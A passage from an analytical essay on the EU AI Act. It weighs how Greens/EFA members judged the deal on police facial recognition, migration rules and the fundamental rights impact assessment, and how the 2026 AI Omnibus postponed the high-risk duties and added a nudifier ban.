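In November 2023 Amnesty International (2023), Access Now, EDRi and other organisations urged the governments not to make the Act "an enabler of mass and discriminatory surveillance". After the deal, Ella Jakubowska said in EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023) that the EU had for the first time "taken steps to legalise live public facial recognition". EDRi admitted that the conditions were narrower than the governments had wanted, but found it illogical to ban emotion recognition in schools and offices but not in policing and migration, where it considered the technology most harmful.

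Tudorache took the opposite view, saying in the European Parliament's press release that the Act offered "strong safeguards" against abuses of technology by public authorities. The argument is that the Act restricts something no EU law had specifically regulated. Previously, a government could have tried to pass a law allowing live facial recognition to catch pickpockets. The Act now prevents this because theft is not on the list of crimes that can justify using the technology.

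The negotiators have the better legal case. The Act does not authorise any police force to use the technology, and its recitals state that it is not meant to provide the legal basis for processing personal data. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that it was wrong to conclude from the exceptions that "things are allowed", because national constitutions also protect fundamental rights. Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* reports that the Commission reminded member states in February 2024 that they may also adopt stricter rules.

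The law already placed some limits on the technology, though. EU data protection law allowed police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, and in July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to find and arrest a peaceful protester.

Jakubowska's objection is stronger as a political prediction. A minister who wants live facial recognition can now present a bill as applying an EU law that lists approved purposes, much as happened with the Belgian bill of December 2024. Nobody knows how many governments would have introduced such surveillance without the Act, so it is unclear whether the Act will lead to more of it or less.

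### The Commission's guidelines and Hungary's Pride law

Two days after the bans took effect in February 2025, the Commission published 135 pages of non-binding guidelines on them, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. *Prohibited practices*, an overview based on the guidelines by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, uses police facial recognition in a shopping mall as an example. The guidelines also help clarify the distinction between live and recorded images, which the Act leaves vague. The Commission treats a delay as significant once the person is likely to have left the place where the camera filmed them.

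Hungary's Pride law of March 2025 lets police use facial recognition for any petty offence, and marchers risk a fine of up to €500, according to the criminal law journal eucrim. If police identify marchers in real time, they break the Act, since attending a banned march is not one of the 16 crimes and carries no prison sentence of four years. Benifei said the law appeared to enable this. A Commission spokesperson was more cautious and said a breach would depend on whether the police used real-time or retrospective software, as Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reported.

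Campaigners consider the Hungarian system real-time. EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* argues that police could film, identify and investigate marchers, and even jaywalkers, on the spot. The ban applies if the system works that way.

But police could also film the march and identify the marchers the next day. The ban would then not apply, although the marchers would receive the same fines and have the same reason to stay away. The main obstacle in the Act would be Article 26, which requires each search to serve the investigation of a specific criminal offence. A petty offence may not count as one. But these conditions are part of the high-risk rules, which had not taken effect when Hungary passed its law and which the AI Omnibus has since postponed.

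In September 2025, before a Pride march in Pécs, three civil liberties organisations urged the Commission to start infringement proceedings against Hungary, according to ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that, a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

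## How Van Sparrentak and the Greens judged the deal

When the negotiators announced their deal in December 2023, Van Sparrentak presented it as a victory over the governments on surveillance. "Europe chooses its own path and does not follow the Chinese surveillance state," she told Reuters. She said that surveillance systems had been restricted after "a huge battle with the EU countries", and that people should be able to walk down the street or go to a festival or football stadium without the government constantly following them.

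That is a fair description of the rules on live identification if "constantly" is taken literally. Police may not leave facial recognition running at a stadium all season to see who turns up, but they may use it for one match, scanning every supporter, if a judge accepts that they need it to find a suspect in a listed crime. Van Sparrentak also spoke before the text was finished, a month before the dispute over looser rules for recorded footage.

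### Watered down but balanced

Van Sparrentak was less enthusiastic in an interview with Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, shortly after the deal. She called the law considerably watered down and said the big technology companies must be delighted with it. The Greens had wanted more rules, and she blamed their failure to get them mainly on an industry lobby of unprecedented size.

Her example was an extra test for high-risk status. Under the Commission's proposal, a stand-alone system counted as high-risk if its use was on the Act's list. The final Act lets the provider argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares a file for a human to assess. Software that sorts asylum applications by language could probably avoid the high-risk duties this way, but software that scores the applicants could not, because a listed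 system that profiles people is always high-risk.

Van Sparrentak told Computable that this filter would not exist without the industry lobby. She may be right, but Parliament had already accepted a filter before it negotiated with the governments. Its position of June 2023 let providers argue that their systems posed no significant risk, but providers had to notify an authority, which then had three months to object. The negotiators weakened this filter, and under the final Act providers assess their own systems, document the result and register them.

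Van Sparrentak's complaint about lobbying concerned the high-risk filter and the rules for large models such as ChatGPT, where France, Germany and Italy had also pushed for lighter obligations. She blamed the governments, not lobbying, for the outcome on surveillance, including facial recognition.

According to Computable, Van Sparrentak still considered the result balanced. About ninety policymakers and lawmakers had to agree in the final 38-hour round, and she said that imbalances disappear by themselves when so many parties need to reach a deal. This argument is weak because negotiators balance the interests of those who can put pressure on them, and asylum seekers could apply far less pressure than France or Google. She was also speaking to an audience of IT companies, and she spent much of the interview assuring them that most of their software would not be high-risk. That may explain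 why she sounded more content with the law than her complaint about dilution suggests.

### The debate of March 2024

On 12 March 2024, the day before the final vote, Van Sparrentak came closest to criticising the bans. In her speech, recorded in the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024), she called the vote "a revolutionary step" and said she was proud of the limits on predictive policing, facial recognition in public and software that claims to recognise people's sexuality. But she said she would have liked "stronger bans closing every loophole", along with binding environmental standards and compulsory testing of all large language models and image generators, and she promised to keep fighting for these.

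She did not say which loopholes she meant. The next day she called the law "a historic milestone" in the group's press release and expressed no reservations about the bans. Van Sparrentak is not known to have directly criticised the exceptions for police or the rules on migration, either in Parliament or in the Dutch and Brussels press.

Her silence is weak evidence that she approved of them. In June 2022 she was the first signatory of amendments to ban remote biometric identification in public spaces and at borders, and she usually left surveillance to Lagodinsky. But other members raised both subjects in the same debate. Cornelia Ernst of The Left said that a long list of exceptions had hollowed out Parliament's ban on live facial recognition, and that the lack of bans in migration was just as bad.

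Lagodinsky was more specific than Van Sparrentak. He told Parliament that the law was weaker than it had wanted but "much better, than no regulation at all". He also said the Greens would have loved a complete ban on biometric facial recognition. The next day he said that the protections against facial recognition "could have been more robust".

He also told Parliament that indiscriminate mass surveillance was no longer possible. This is roughly right for policing in public spaces, because the Act only lets police search for particular people. It is too strong for border crossings, where the ban barely applies.

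In the same Greens/EFA release, Lagodinsky defended the migration rules by saying that AI used for migration "is deemed high-risk and is therefore subject to certain obligations". This is accurate, but the Commission had already classified migration as high-risk in its 2021 proposal. The Greens had wanted to ban remote biometric identification in migration, so the final rules were much closer to the Commission's original position than to theirs.

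### New bans and environmental duties

The new bans are a more convincing gain. The Commission proposed four bans, and the Act passed in 2024 has eight. The four additions cover emotion recognition at work and in education, some biometric categorisation, some predictive policing, and building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or camera footage. The Greens had proposed wider versions of all four additions in 2022, although other groups wanted such bans too.

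The ban on scraping survived almost intact, but the ban on predictive policing shrank much more. It covers predictions that a particular person will commit a crime only when those predictions are based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use software to predict where burglaries will happen, which the Greens had also wanted to ban. Lagodinsky claimed only a ban on "certain instances of predictive policing".

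The Act's environmental duties are modest. Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, must document how much energy the models consume and show this to the authorities on request, but the Act sets no limit on consumption. Van Sparrentak evidently knew that this fell short, since she asked for binding standards the day before the vote.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

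The fundamental rights impact assessment was probably the group's best claim to have improved the high-risk rules. The Commission's proposal did not include one, and it placed most duties on the companies that build AI systems, which may know little about how a particular welfare office or police force will use them. The assessment requires some of these users to consider the consequences before they start using a system.

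Social Europe's *The AI Act deregulation in disguise* says the duty covers public bodies and private providers of services of general interest, such as hospitals and schools, when they use high-risk systems. Article 27 of the Act also covers banks that use AI to assess creditworthiness and insurers that use it to price life and health insurance, but it exempts systems used to run critical infrastructure. Police and migration authorities are public bodies, so they must carry out the assessment too.

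Before first using a system, they must describe:

- how they will use it, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what specific harm it could do them;
- who will supervise it;
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

They then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. They do not need its approval.

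Parliament had wanted a much stricter assessment in June 2023.

| | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Almost all users of listed high-risk systems, including private employers | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain banks and insurers |
| Preventing harm | A detailed plan to reduce the harm; without one, the user may not start | Measures to take if the harm occurs |
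| Consulting those affected | Required as far as possible, except for small companies | Optional |
| Environmental harm | Included | Not included |
| Publication | Public authorities publish a summary | Public authorities publish a summary, except for policing and migration uses |

The greatest loss was probably the duty not to start using a system without a credible plan to prevent harm. Suppose the Dutch tax authority had assessed its childcare benefits model under the final Act. It would have had to record that the model was likely to affect parents without Dutch nationality in particular, and what a false accusation could do to them. It could then have submitted the form and started using the model. Under Parliament's version, it would also have needed a credible plan to prevent the harm and would have had to try to consult the parents' representatives.

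The final version may still do some good. Officials who have put a risk in writing will find it harder to say later that nobody could have foreseen it. A court or journalist may also be able to obtain the document, though this is less likely in policing and migration.

### The vote and the Pirates

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) lists Van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky among those in favour, along with Alexandra Geese and Alviina Alametsä, who had signed the main amendment for a full ban with them. Among Greens/EFA members, 58 voted for the Act and six against. Most of The Left voted against. Svenja Hahn, the liberal shadow rapporteur, abstained.

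Two of the six opponents in the Greens/EFA group were the French members Benoît Biteau and Damien Carême. The other four belonged to Pirate parties, which campaign for digital rights: Patrick Breyer from Germany, and Markéta Gregorová, Marcel Kolaja and Mikuláš Peksa from Czechia.

Patrick Breyer said in *Pirates*, a press release issued before the vote, that Parliament had "set out to ban biometric mass surveillance in Europe" but was "legitimising it". He listed technologies that governments could still use, including live facial recognition, searches of camera recordings even for petty offences, racial classification and video "lie detectors". Most of the list is accurate, although live facial recognition is allowed only under strict conditions. Racial classification is the most doubtful item, because it depends on how courts read the badly worded exemption for police.

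Kolaja was glad that the Act included rules he had negotiated for software that monitors students during online exams. He still concluded that "the negatives outweigh the positives", because he believed the Act explicitly legalised cameras that could track who had been where and with whom.

The two sides of the group agreed on most of the Act's faults, but Lagodinsky compared it with having no law, while Breyer compared it with the ban that Parliament had adopted nine months earlier. Breyer's position fits better with some negotiators' commitment in November 2022 not to accept an Act without a ban on biometric mass surveillance.

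If Parliament had rejected the deal, it would probably not have got a stricter one, because the governments had already refused a full ban and elections were due in June. This supports Lagodinsky's comparison. But if all 58 of the group's supporters of the Act had voted against it, it would still have passed by 465 votes to 104, so the group could have opposed it on principle without putting the other rules at risk. Doing so would have weakened the group's position in later negotiations, because a rapporteur has little reason to make concessions to a group that takes them and then votes no.

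### The AI Omnibus

Van Sparrentak negotiated the AI Omnibus alongside Gregorová, one of the Pirates who had voted against the Act. Greens/EFA's *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU* called the Commission's proposal an attempt at deregulation "under the pretext of cutting red tape". Van Sparrentak and Gregorová tried to keep the existing rules intact and to add a ban on "nudifier" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude.

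Their amendment for the group, number 175, would ban AI systems that can generate sexualised or intimate images, video or audio of people and facilitate their distribution without consent. The group credits the eventual ban to its initiative. But the European Parliament's *Amendementen 171* (2026), a Dutch edition of amendments from February, contains similar proposals from Social Democrats, liberals, The Left and the Belgian conservative Assita Kanko.

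In the same document, Pernando Barrena Arza of The Left proposed reviving the full ban on live identification by police. His amendment 178 deleted all three exceptions, and his amendment 180 deleted the safeguards that a full ban would make unnecessary. He tabled both in his own name rather than for his group. His ban was narrower than the one the Greens had sought in 2022, because it covered neither recordings nor private users.

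Van Sparrentak and Gregorová did not sign Barrena Arza's amendments, but the Greens may still have supported the demand, since members can vote for amendments they have not signed. Members tabled more than 400 amendments to the draft report, numbered up to 450 in the Publications Office of the EU's *AMENDMENTS*. The final Omnibus did not include the ban Barrena Arza proposed.

The Greens also defended the existing high-risk rules. The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems they had declared not high-risk under the filter. Van Sparrentak and Gregorová proposed keeping the requirement, as did members of several other groups. The Left proposed deleting the filter, which Van Sparrentak had blamed on lobbyists in 2023.

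Most of Van Sparrentak's public criticism in 2026 concerned exemptions for products. In March she objected to a German Christian Democratic proposal to take medical devices, toys, smartwatches and smart glasses out of the Act. When the talks broke down in late April, Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026) quoted her as calling the breakdown "a German EPP coup together with the far right". She said the centre-right EPP was risking legal chaos for the sake of the "aggressive Tech lobby" and a handful of German companies.

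That complaint has some outside support. Kiorri (2026), in *The EU simplified its toughest AI law*, reported that Siemens and ASML had lobbied hard to take machinery out of the AI Act, and the deal of 7 May did so. But ASML is Dutch, so the pressure did not come only from Germany.

Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). In Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban*, Van Sparrentak said the negotiators had turned an attempt to weaken the rules into "a Green win especially for women and children" and had kept deregulation by Big Tech to a minimum.

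Lagodinsky had been less enthusiastic in May, when he told Kiorri that the agreement was "something that we can be okay with" and that he did not consider it a catastrophe. But he called the exclusion of machinery "a first step into fragmenting AI regulation" and warned against constantly reopening laws and taking shortcuts.

### Waiting for the safeguards

The Omnibus postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Parliament's announcement of the deal, these uses include biometrics, law enforcement and border management. Greens/EFA's *AI trilogue* (2026) counted the fundamental rights impact assessment among the elements the negotiators had protected. The negotiators kept the assessment, but most of those who must carry it out now have 16 more months before the duty applies.

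The delay matters most where the Greens had asked for a ban and got high-risk rules instead. Suppose a border force starts using software in January 2027 to assess which travellers are likely to overstay their visas. Under the original timetable, it would have had to carry out an impact assessment first and have trained staff supervise the system. It can now use the software for eleven months before the Act imposes either duty, although data protection law still applies. It may have even longer, because the Act gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. With the later start date, more systems will probably count as older.

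The conditions for searching recorded footage are also postponed until December 2027. Until then, people filmed at a demonstration have to rely on national law and data protection law.

The Omnibus did not postpone the ban on live identification, so police who want to use an exception to the ban arguably already have to complete an impact assessment. The Commission justified the delay for high-risk systems by the lack of technical standards, which companies need to show that they comply, but police do not need such standards to refrain from using a system.

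Lagodinsky defended the migration rules in March 2024, arguing that they came with obligations. Most of those obligations will start to apply almost four years after the deal, unless lawmakers postpone them again.
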